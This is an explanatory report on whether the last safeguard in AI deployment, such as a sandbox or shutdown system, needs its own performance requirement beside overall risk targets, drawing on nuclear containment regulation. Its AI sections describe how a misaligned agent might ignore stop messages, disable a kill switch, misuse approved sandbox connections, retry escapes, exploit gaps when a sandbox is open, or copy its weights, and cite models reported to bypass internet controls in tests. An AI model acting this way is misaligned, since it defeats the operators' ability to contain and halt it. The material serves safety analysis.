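# Separate performance requirements for the last barrier in AI deployment, beside aggregate risk targets

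## Overall risk targets and the question of the last barrier

An aggregate risk target is a cap on how often, or with what probability, an AI system may cause a stated harm, counting the effect of all its safeguards together. The developer is free to choose how to meet it. The last barrier is the safeguard that remains on a path to harm after all the earlier ones have failed. For an AI system, it might be a sandbox or a shutdown system. A separate requirement for the last barrier sets how well it must perform, even if the system already meets the overall cap. Nuclear regulators had to decide whether to set such a requirement for the containment building around a reactor, and much of the argument comes from them.

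### The safeguards around a frontier AI system

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. Their first safeguard is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In adversarial training, the developer writes attacks meant to draw out harmful behaviour and trains the model to refuse them. Developers hope the resulting model will behave as they intend and refuse dangerous requests.

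The developer can put filters around the trained model to screen its inputs and outputs, and monitors to check users' requests, the model's written reasoning or its internal computations for signs of trouble. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and machines the model's actions can reach. A shutdown system lets the operator halt the model, or cut off its computing power and permissions. Training affects what the model tries to do, but a sandbox has to work even if the training has failed.

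None of these safeguards is close to perfect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, looked at developers' own figures for attacks in which someone crafts an input to get round a model's safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the range of real uses. Developers therefore stack safeguards, so that a second may catch what the first missed.

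### Defence in depth

Engineers call this stacking defence in depth. The phrase comes from military strategy, where it meant slowing an enemy's advance with several lines of defence instead of relying on one strong line. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) illustrate the engineering version by arguing that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into making that one reliable. Using different types of engine, such as nuclear steam and diesel, would make a total loss of power less likely still.

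The claim is too strong as arithmetic. If each of the four engines fails on one voyage in 100, and the failures are independent, all four fail together on one voyage in 100 million. A single engine that failed less often than that would be the better choice. The claim makes more sense as an engineering judgement that nobody is likely to build such an engine, or to be able to show that they had. Much of the dispute over last barriers is about whether that judgement is right and how far it applies beyond engines.

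In nuclear safety, defence in depth means using several independent layers of safety systems or physical barriers, some to prevent accidents and others to limit their consequences. Drouin and colleagues trace the idea in reactor safety back to the 1950s and found that official documents had never defined it consistently. In its online glossary, the NRC calls for independent and redundant layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", while its strategic plan uses the phrase "successive compensatory measures". The two wordings leave unclear whether several copies of one safety system would count as several layers, and neither gives a figure for how well any layer must perform.

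Some rules in this tradition are more definite without being numerical. A US standard for preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions includes a "double-contingency principle": a process should be designed so that an accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in its conditions. This is a structural requirement, which applies to the design whatever the estimated probability of an accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives another structural requirement, that no single failure shall cause loss of life, as an example of a safety goal.

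For AI, Bengio and colleagues picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The first layers are training, controls such as filters, and monitoring after release. The final layer is society's capacity to resist harm and recover from it, which no developer controls. In this report, the last barrier is the last safeguard that the operator controls.

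### Aggregate risk targets

Several older industries set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a risk between two such limits must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means the operator keeps reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

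An overall risk target means little until someone specifies which harms, period and area it covers. The US rules for rocket launches show why the choice of harms matters. Regulators used to set three separate limits, each of about 30 in a million, for the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total hardly changed, but a launch with more risk from debris and less from blast could now pass where it would have failed before. The old limits applied to hazards rather than safeguards, so they were not requirements for a last barrier. But regulators who set only an overall target lose control over the mix in the same way, whether it is a mix of hazards or of safeguards.

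A large part of the case for aggregate targets is that they let companies choose their own safeguards. In the simplest version, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a company whose estimated risk is too high must bring it below the limit before proceeding, but may use any safety measures to do so. AI changes quickly, and a regulator who prescribed particular safeguards today might lock in poor ones. A limit on risk gives companies a reason to look for cheaper and better safeguards. The drawback is that the regulator has to check whether each company's estimate is sound, and the company has a strong incentive to produce a low one.

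### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues offer companies and regulators guidance on defining and using risk thresholds for AI. They first distinguish these from thresholds based on a model's capabilities or the amount of computing used to train it. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One example is a rule that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A risk threshold is an aggregate risk target in the sense used here, although for harms that already occur without AI, they would usually limit the increase AI causes, not the total. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards before going further.

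Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. But capability is much easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

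A risk model links a company's risk threshold to its capability threshold. It lays out the steps from a capability to a harm, with an estimate of how likely each step is. The company uses the model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

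The paper also allows a more direct use of risk thresholds, in which a company compares its risk estimate with the threshold before making a decision. For now, it recommends that such comparisons inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing the threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. The main reason for caution is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well, because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and some ways of failing will not have occurred to anyone. If estimates improve, the paper would give risk thresholds more weight. It also says that regulators have a better claim than companies to set them. The paper includes defence in depth, without attaching a number to it, among several principles of safe design to weigh alongside the risk estimates when setting capability thresholds.

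This statement dates from a time when three companies had published policies with capability thresholds. By November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still mostly use capability as a proxy for risk. They argue that this makes it harder to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be, because nothing ties the safeguard to a particular accident. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that there is no wide agreement on the criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable.

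Research on the estimates has moved further. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each scenario into the frequency of the events that start it, the probability that the rest of the chain follows, and the size of the harm. It also reports a proposal to combine firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. Adding a separate requirement for the last barrier to an aggregate risk target would produce a similar combination.

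### Two designs with the same risk

The method that Jackson and colleagues describe has nearly the structure needed to state the problem of the last barrier. Fix the harm, so that its size drops out, and take a single path to it. Let f be the upstream failure frequency, meaning how often per year all the earlier safeguards fail and the last barrier has to act. Each such occasion is a demand on the barrier. Let q be the conditional failure probability, the probability that the barrier fails given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. With T as the aggregate risk target,

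**risk = f × q, and the target requires f × q ≤ T.**

If there are several paths to the same harm, their products add up, and the sum has to stay at or below T.

The words "given that" mean that q applies to a model that has already got past its training and its monitors. A sandbox may do worse against such a model than in routine tests. Defined this way, the formula does not assume that safeguards fail independently, but the estimates people put into it may. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

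The numbers in this example are invented. Let the target T be one serious incident per system in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. Across 1,000 such systems, that would come to about one incident a century.

Design A has middling upstream safeguards and a strong sandbox. Suppose the system is in a position to cause the incident ten times a year, its training fails on one in 100 of those occasions, and the monitor misses one in ten of those failures. Then the rate of demands on the sandbox is f = 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻² a year, or one per century. The sandbox fails on one demand in 1,000, so q = 10⁻³.

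In Design B, training and monitoring fail together only once in 100,000 years, so f = 10⁻⁵. The design has no working last barrier, so the incident follows whenever both fail, and q = 1.

| | Upstream failures per year (f) | Failure probability of last barrier (q) | Risk per year (f × q) | Meets T = 10⁻⁵? | Meets q* = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Design B | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes | No |

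The two designs are equally good when judged by the aggregate target alone. Suppose a separate requirement, q*, allows the last barrier to fail on at most one demand in ten. Design A passes easily, because meeting T already required its sandbox to be 100 times better than that, but Design B fails. With these values of T and q*, the separate requirement makes a difference only when the estimated f is below 10⁻⁴ a year, so it constrains only the developers who claim the most for their upstream safeguards.

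The developer of Design B has a fair complaint. The rule would oblige it to build and maintain a barrier that, on its own estimate, would have to act once in 100,000 years. Adding a barrier that just met the requirement would lower its estimated risk to 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of the target. But with q at 0.1, the developer could also weaken its upstream safeguards until f reached 10⁻⁴, which would return the estimated risk to the target of 10⁻⁵. A separate requirement therefore guarantees that the last barrier provides some of the protection, but not that the estimated risk is lower. A defender of the rule has to explain why protection in the last barrier is worth requiring when the total risk is the same.

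Even if there is good reason to reject Design B, that reason may not justify a fixed number such as 0.1. Someone might think that every dangerous system needs a working last barrier, and so favour a structural requirement, but doubt that any one figure for the barrier's performance could be right for all such systems.

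## Which safeguard is the last one, and what its performance means

A limit on how often the last barrier may fail applies to one safeguard, so someone has to identify which safeguard that is. An AI system can do harm in many ways, and the last safeguard against one harm may do nothing to prevent another.

### A barrier belongs to a path

In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) surveyed how several industries use the word "barrier" and found no common definition. He defines a barrier as any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents. A barrier in this sense relates to a particular hazard or sequence of events, so a fire door is a barrier against fire but not against flooding.

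The last barrier is the final safeguard under the operator's control that can still act on a particular path to a particular harm. For example, an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools) might break out of its sandbox, then break into another company's machines and steal records. If the break-in takes an hour, a shutdown system may have time to act, in which case it is the last barrier and the sandbox is one of the earlier safeguards whose failures make up f. If the break-in takes a second, the sandbox is the last barrier.

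Sklet reserves the word "barrier" for functions that directly and significantly affect the course of an accident, which rules out many useful measures. Testing a gas detector, for example, makes it more reliable, but only the detector gives the alarm. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), similarly excludes written procedures. It says that people tend to call anything helpful a barrier, which makes it difficult to set verifiable requirements. By this standard, an AI company's incident policy cannot be its last barrier, but the engineer on duty who cuts off an agent's access can be part of one.

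### Preventing harm and limiting it

Some barriers stop a harm from happening, while others keep it from growing. The same device can do either, depending on which event the analysis starts from. Sklet gives the example of a system that shuts down an industrial process when the pressure rises too high. It prevents a leak, but the excess pressure has already occurred by the time it acts.

Shutdown of an AI system is ambiguous in the same way. In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) describe a kill switch as a way to quickly stop processes that seem to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event, which suggests that its purpose is to limit harm. But they also compare it with refinery safety systems, which halt a process when hazardous conditions appear, ideally before anyone is hurt.

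The difference affects the calculation because f × q counts harms of a fixed size. Suppose a shutdown system stops a thieving agent after it has taken $200,000. The shutdown has prevented the harm covered by the aggregate target if that target concerns thefts above $1 million, but not if it concerns thefts of any size, even though the shutdown may have saved a great deal of money. A regulator who wants to give credit for limiting harm therefore has to specify a size in the target, or set several targets for harms of different sizes. As a general principle, the PSA puts measures that make an accident less likely ahead of those that reduce its consequences, though it adds that operators often need both.

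### Hard cases

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) counts monitoring and intervention as parts of a sandbox, alongside isolation. Many sandboxes have an approved connection to the outside, perhaps so that an agent can download software. An agent can misuse this connection without the isolation failing, because its designers meant it to let that traffic through. The last barrier on this path is whatever inspects the traffic, such as a gateway that blocks suspicious requests. If nothing inspects it, only a shutdown system is left. Shutdown can prevent a harm that takes many messages, provided the alarm comes early. If the first message carries confidential data out, shutdown can only limit the loss.

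Some shutdown systems amount to a message telling the model to stop. How much protection this gives depends on what has gone wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes, in which an AI system does harm without knowing it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Such an agent would probably obey a stop message, which could prevent a power cut if it came in time. A misaligned agent might ignore the message, because its obedience depended on training that has already failed. In that case q may be close to 1, and the message neither prevents nor limits the harm.

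For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider and restricts what it can reach. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. An operator can cut the connections in the harness without the model's cooperation. This shutdown is a barrier separate from alignment, and it can prevent harm or limit it, depending on when it acts. It must be out of the agent's reach, however, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the possibility that an agent able to escape its bounds could also turn off the switch.

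A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Once a copy is on someone else's machines, the operator's shutdown system cannot reach it, so the last barrier against harm by that copy was the security around the weights. A shutdown can prevent the harm if it cuts the connection before the copying finishes. After that, it can limit the harm only if the operator's own copies are contributing to it.

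A government might then try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law, and calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Officials would first have to find the hardware, and on-site backup power could then keep it running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events. Cutting grid power would not count as the last barrier here even if it were a strong backstop, because the operator does not control it.

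A developer that openly releases a model's weights has no last barrier. Other people can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer's shutdown system doesn't prevent or limit what they do with it. Even if one calls the release decision the last barrier, it has no probability of failure on demand, because the developer makes it once, before any demand arises. So q is 1 in the formula, and the developer can meet the target only by keeping f low. A separate requirement with q* below 1 would therefore forbid the open release of any model with a path to the stated harm, however unlikely that path was.

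This is a large consequence, but a regulator could soften it by treating whoever runs the model as the operator. A company that hosts an open model can sandbox it and shut it down, so shutdown may prevent or limit harm in the usual way, but the switch works only on the company's own copy. Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, told IT Brew that control of AI is a local problem, and likened a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet.

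In misuse through chat, a person gets help from the model and then does the harm. A sandbox around the model is little use, because the danger is in the answer, which reaches the user through the ordinary chat window. The last barrier under the developer's control may be a filter on the model's output. There may be further checks outside the company, such as DNA synthesis firms screening orders for dangerous sequences. Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers could not do severe harm even with access to a dangerous model.

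If an outside check fails with probability r once the filter has failed, the risk on that path is f × q × r. It makes sense to count r when estimating the total risk, but less sense to count it towards a requirement on the developer, who could then run a weaker filter because another company was careful. The process industry has a similar division. A model of protection layers from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) includes both the plant's emergency response and the surrounding community's. Shutdown, which cuts off the user, prevents the harm if the user does not yet have a usable answer. If they have one but still need more help, it may limit the harm, and otherwise it does nothing.

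The definition is hardest to apply to agents that are useful only if they can act outside a sandbox. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that sandboxing can make agents less efficient and forces a trade-off between safety and usability. An agent meant to pay invoices would be useless in complete isolation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack that would make a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools take irreversible actions. The survey lists permission gates and human approval among the possible safeguards. The last barrier for such an agent is likely to be a check of this kind on each action, and the check may differ between payments and emails.

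Shutdown mostly limits harm in this case rather than preventing it. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* explains that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and that halting further changes to customer records does not correct earlier ones. Shutdown prevents a wrongful payment only if the payment is still pending and the system cancels it as well as stopping the agent.

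### Bypass

A bypass is a path to harm that does not pass through the last barrier at all. An unfiltered approved connection bypasses a sandbox's isolation, and a copy of the weights on someone else's machines bypasses the operator's shutdown system. Let b be the frequency of harm by such paths, in events per year. Then

**total risk = f × q + b.**

Improving the barrier lowers q but does not change b. If Design A from the earlier example, with f = 10⁻² a year and q = 10⁻³, also has a bypass with b = 10⁻⁴, the total risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, eleven times the target of 10⁻⁵. Making the sandbox ten times better reduces the total only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Even a perfect sandbox, which would pass any separate requirement on q, would leave the total at ten times the target.

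Nuclear engineers have studied a physical version of this problem. In some reactors, pipes connect the high-pressure cooling system to low-pressure equipment outside the containment building, the final barrier against a release. Valves keep the two apart. If the valves fail, the low-pressure piping may burst. If emergency cooling also fails, the core melts and radioactive material escapes directly outside the building, however strong the containment is.

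The NRC's *Issue 105* records an early estimate of the risk for boiling water reactors, a common US type. The boundary between the two systems had failed three times in about 200 reactor-years, or about 0.015 times per reactor-year. Analysts put the chance of a burst after such a failure at one in ten, which gave 1.5 × 10⁻³ bursts per reactor-year. After allowing for the other failures needed, they estimated about 6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per reactor-year. The NRC gave the issue high priority. Later, more detailed studies found little risk from this path at the plants examined, and the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. So a bypass is not necessarily a large part of the risk, but a test of the containment could not have shown whether it was.

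People also use "bypass" more loosely. Gulf News reports that during tests in July 2026 OpenAI's models "bypassed" controls meant to keep them off the internet. If those controls covered the route the models took, the controls failed, and the event counts towards q. It was a bypass in the sense used here only if they did not cover that route. A developer can fix a failure by strengthening the barrier, but has to close a bypass or put a barrier on it.

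### What a performance requirement has to specify

So far, q has stood for the barrier's whole performance, but measuring it requires deciding what counts as a failure. *Level of confidence of a safety barrier*, from the EU's rail agency (ERA), defines the probability of failure on demand for a given effectiveness and response time, under stated conditions and within a stated period. Without those details, two people could test the same sandbox and honestly report very different values of q.

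The table gives sample requirements for five dimensions of performance. The numbers are invented.

| | Sandbox | Shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | When an agent tries to leave after its training and monitoring have failed, it reaches an unapproved machine in at most 1 in 100 episodes, however many attempts each episode contains. | When an operator orders a stop and the model does not cooperate, the system fails to stop the agent on at most 1 in 1,000 orders. |
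| Speed | The gateway closes the agent's connection within 0.1 seconds of a request to an unapproved address. | The system cuts the agent's access to tools and networks within 30 seconds of its first unauthorised action. |
| How long it must hold | The sandbox withstands 72 hours of continuous attempts without help from staff. | The agent stays stopped until two named people approve a restart. |
| Coverage | The sandbox controls every route from the agent to another machine, including approved connections and shared storage. | The system stops every copy of the agent that the operator runs, on its own or rented hardware, and cancels the agent's pending instructions. |
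| Availability | Every part of the boundary is in force for at least 99.9% of the time that the agent runs. | The system, and a person authorised to use it, are ready for at least 99.9% of the time that the agent runs. |

The wording about episodes matters because an agent can try again. If each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of escaping. A developer could describe that sandbox as failing once in 1,000 attempts or as failing on most demands.

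For comparison, Sklet reproduces the bands in IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry. For systems that act on demand, the loosest band covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100 up to, but not including, 1 in 10, so the q* of 0.1 in the earlier example would just miss it. The strictest band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. For functions in continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, which may suit a sandbox wall better, since the wall has to work whenever the agent runs.

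Speed is mainly a problem for active barriers, which have to detect something, decide what to do and act. Sklet measures response time from the deviation that should have triggered the barrier to the point where the barrier has fulfilled its function. A shutdown system that cuts access one second after the order is still slow if the operator took an hour to notice the problem. The sample requirement therefore counts time from the agent's first unauthorised action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly requires that an AI safeguard's alarm activate the authority to intervene within the time available.

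A barrier also has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. A sandbox has to withstand repeated escape attempts, perhaps over a weekend when few staff are at work. A shutdown system has to keep the agent off, because a scheduled job might restart it the next morning even if the shutdown met its speed requirement.

Coverage is separate from reliability. Sklet gives the example of an emergency valve that closes every time but leaks, so it does not fully stop the flow. A shutdown system that always stops 95 of an operator's 100 agents has the same defect. With AI, it is often unclear what the system should cover. Ji and colleagues describe possible kill switches at each layer of the technology behind AI. A US bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear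 what the proposed switches would shut off. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may have to cut both agents' access to networks and their links to the infrastructure running their models.

Availability is the easiest dimension to overlook, because a missing barrier causes no trouble until it is needed. According to the NRC, the Palisades reactor in Michigan ran for about a year and a half with containment isolation valves locked open in a bypass line, without the operators knowing. Tests of how well the valves closed would have been poor evidence of the protection they gave during that time.

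Gaps in availability can easily account for most of q. Suppose a sandbox fails on 1 demand in 1,000 when it is active, but a configuration error leaves it open 1% of the time. If demands arrive at random times, q is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the failure rate found in testing. q would be higher still if an agent could detect when the sandbox was open and act then.

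## Why nuclear regulators gave containment its own requirement

The containment building around a nuclear reactor is a well-documented case of a last barrier with its own performance goal. The NRC approved that goal in 1990, when it already had targets for the overall risk a reactor posed to people living nearby. Its advisers were still arguing in 1999 about what could justify having both.

### Core damage, containment and release

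A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments left in the fuel are intensely radioactive. They keep producing heat after shutdown, so water has to keep flowing over the fuel. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage. Core damage wrecks the reactor, but it harms nobody outside unless radioactive material escapes to the environment, which engineers call a release.

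Three barriers normally keep a reactor's radioactive material from escaping. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, a 1990 study of five American plants that engineers usually cite as NUREG-1150, lists them as the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a strong shell of concrete or steel. In most meltdowns the first two fail in turn, and only the containment remains. Core damage is therefore the demand on the containment, and its frequency is f. The probability that the containment then fails is q, which the NRC calls the conditional containment failure probability.

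The study contrasts two accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment largely worked and the health consequences were minor. At Chernobyl in 1986, the structures around the reactor failed early, which made the radioactive release larger.

A late containment failure can do much less harm than an early one, because while the containment holds, radioactive particles settle out of the air inside it, sprays wash out more, and people nearby have time to leave. The analysts therefore treated early failure, late failure and bypass separately instead of reporting a single probability of failure.

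### How the NRC arrived at a number

American regulators wanted a strong containment long before they had a figure for how often it could be allowed to fail. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* quotes a 1957 government study, which argued that even destroying a reactor core would not endanger the public unless the reactor vessel and the building around it also failed. By 1967 a senior official was describing three successive lines of defence: good design and construction, systems to stop a mishap from growing, and containment.

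In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC set the first numerical targets, which concerned the health of people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These are aggregate risk targets, so they depend on everything between the fuel and a death, including the roads people would use to evacuate. To compare the Zion plant in Illinois with the targets, NUREG-1150 had to estimate how fast people would leave, and it assumed that 99.5% of those within ten miles would evacuate.

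The same statement proposed, for further study, a goal that depended less on the plant's surroundings. Under this goal, a large release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, or 10⁻⁶ a year. This is also an aggregate target, but it covers events only up to the release of radioactive material from the plant.

In June 1990 the Commission decided how its staff should use these goals, and its secretary recorded the decision in *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990). The staff could divide the large-release goal into one objective for preventing core damage and another for containing it, so that designs would balance the two. For prevention, the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than one core damage accident in 10,000 years of operation, or 10⁻⁴ a year. For containment, it did not object to a failure probability of 0.1 in the new "evolutionary"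 designs, improved versions of existing water-cooled reactors.

The figure of 0.1 was already in use. The NRC's letter to General Electric (GE), *Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Containment Performance Criteria*, quotes it from the August 1987 terms for reviewing one of GE's new designs. Taylor (1990) brought the figure to the Commission in January 1990 and gave the staff's reasons in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, usually known as SECY-90-016.

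Taylor, who headed the NRC's staff, supported probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list every accident sequence they can think of and estimate how often each would happen. But he pointed out that the sequences in question were expected only about once in a million years. Analysts had too little data on failures with a shared cause, could not easily put numbers on human error, and could not be sure that their list was complete. A reliable containment meant "not putting all the eggs in one basket", and a criterion for it would keep it in balance with prevention.

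That is an argument for having a containment goal, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 0.1. The best explanation may be that 0.1 connects two other goals. The staff also wanted new designs to keep core damage below 10⁻⁵ a year, and 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 gives the large-release goal of 10⁻⁶.

The Commission's reply to SECY-90-016, in Chilk (1990), *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, kept the 0.1 limit for containment failure and the 10⁻⁶ goal for large releases but rejected 10⁻⁵ for core damage. Industry had volunteered to meet that figure, and the Commission did not want to make a voluntary target a requirement. The core damage goal therefore stayed at 10⁻⁴ a year. A plant that only just met the core damage and containment goals would have a containment failure frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the large-release goal if every such failure caused a large release.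 The NRC's own history of defence in depth includes a proposal for a stricter limit of one containment failure in 100 severe accidents, which would have closed this gap.

The staff offered designers the option of avoiding the probability altogether by showing that the containment would stay within a set limit on mechanical stress for at least 24 hours after core damage began, and would keep preventing uncontrolled releases after that. Taylor chose 24 hours because enough of the airborne radioactivity inside would have decayed by then for operators to deliberately vent some of it without exceeding the guideline doses. An engineer can check such a rule by calculating temperatures and pressures, without estimating how often anything fails.

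The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, reported that its steering committee opposed an explicit probability for containment, arguing that it could distort the balance of a design and discourage new ways of protecting the core. The Commission partly accepted this. It told the staff not to let the goal discourage prevention and to consider physical alternatives. It also ruled that 0.1, the best-known numerical criterion for a last barrier, was a basis for guidance and not "a requirement in and of itself". It had already said that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

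In 1993, a later paper, SECY-93-087, and the Commission's order on it set out approved positions on severe accidents for advanced designs. Reviewers came to use the two forms of the containment goal together. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident*, a review of another GE design, lists both: containment should stay intact for about 24 hours in the more likely severe accidents, and the conditional containment failure probability should be below 0.1 across all core damage sequences. The review calls this probability the "conditional core damage probability", which must be a mistake, because the probability of core damage given core damage is 1. SECY-90-016 uses the correct term.

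### Which goal binds

A designer who has to meet all the goals needs to know which is strictest. For the containment, the large-release goal implies q ≤ 10⁻⁶/f, and the containment goal separately requires q ≤ 0.1. For simplicity, the table assumes that every containment failure causes a large release.

| Core damage per year (f) | q allowed by the large-release goal | q allowed by the containment goal | Stricter goal | Releases per year at the stricter limit |
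|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.1 | Large release | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither, they coincide | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | No limit | 0.1 | Containment | 10⁻⁸ |

At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, a reactor with no containment could still produce large releases at a tenth of the permitted rate. Only the containment goal would then set any requirement for the building. NUREG-1150 also advises caution about estimated risks at or below 10⁻⁷ a year, because events outside the study might matter more than those in it.

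The crossover point moves if some containment failures are too small or too late to count as large releases. If only one in five counts, the large-release goal allows q to be as high as 0.05 at a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, and 0.5 at 10⁻⁵. The containment goal is then stricter at any frequency below 5 × 10⁻⁵. How often the separate requirement matters therefore depends on the definition of a large release, which the Commission had not agreed on in 1990.

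GE's design for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor included a vent to relieve pressure in the containment before it burst. GE estimated core damage at about 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year. It also estimated that the containment would fail in about half of core damage accidents without the vent and in about 6% with it. The vent made almost no difference to the frequency of core damage, and the design met the health objectives by a wide margin either way. A regulator with only those objectives would have had no reason to ask for the vent, but the design needed it to meet the containment goal, which allowed failure in at most 10% of core damage accidents.

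Whether the large-release goal would be met without the vent depends on how many containment failures would be large releases. Failures would occur at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is three times the goal if all of them were large releases but within it if only one in five was.

GE and the staff had agreed to define containment failure as uncontrollable leakage, so a controlled release through the vent did not count as a failure. The Electric Power Research Institute called the idea of a vent undesirable and possibly unworkable. The Commission approved it, provided that a fuller review weighed its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

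The goal also applied to an average, "weighted over credible core damage sequences", so a design could meet it even if its containment always failed in some kinds of accident, and the result depended on which sequences counted as credible. Suppose the containment fails 5% of the time in 95% of core damage accidents and always fails in the remaining 5%. The average is 0.0975, which meets the goal. The makers of another new design, the System 80+, proposed to count as credible only sequences more frequent than 10⁻⁶ a year. They also proposed to exclude rare external events, expected less than once in 100,000 years, that would wreck the core and the containment together. Excluding these events would improve the calculated q because they are the ones in which a containment is least likely to help.

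### What studies of real containments found

NUREG-1150 estimated how likely the containments at five nuclear plants were to fail early if an accident that began inside the plant damaged the core. The average estimates differ by a factor of about 50 across the plants.

| Plant | Type of containment | Early failure, given core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | Large building kept below atmospheric pressure | About 1% |
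| Zion | Large dry building | About 1% |
| Sequoyah | Building with ice to condense steam | 12% |
| Grand Gulf | Mark III, with a pool of water to condense steam | 50% |
| Peach Bottom | Mark I, a smaller design with a pool | 56% |

The causes of early containment failure also differed. At Peach Bottom, the main threat was molten fuel attacking the containment directly. At Grand Gulf, it was burning hydrogen, and the chance of early failure rose to 85% in a prolonged loss of electrical power. Surry and Zion did well partly because the cooling system would probably have lost its pressure before the fuel melted through the vessel, so the fuel would not spray out. In an extreme and very unlikely case at Surry, with high pressure and a large hole in the vessel, the estimated chance of early failure rose to about 30%. The analysts relied heavily on expert judgement and warned against treating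 any plant's result as typical of its class.

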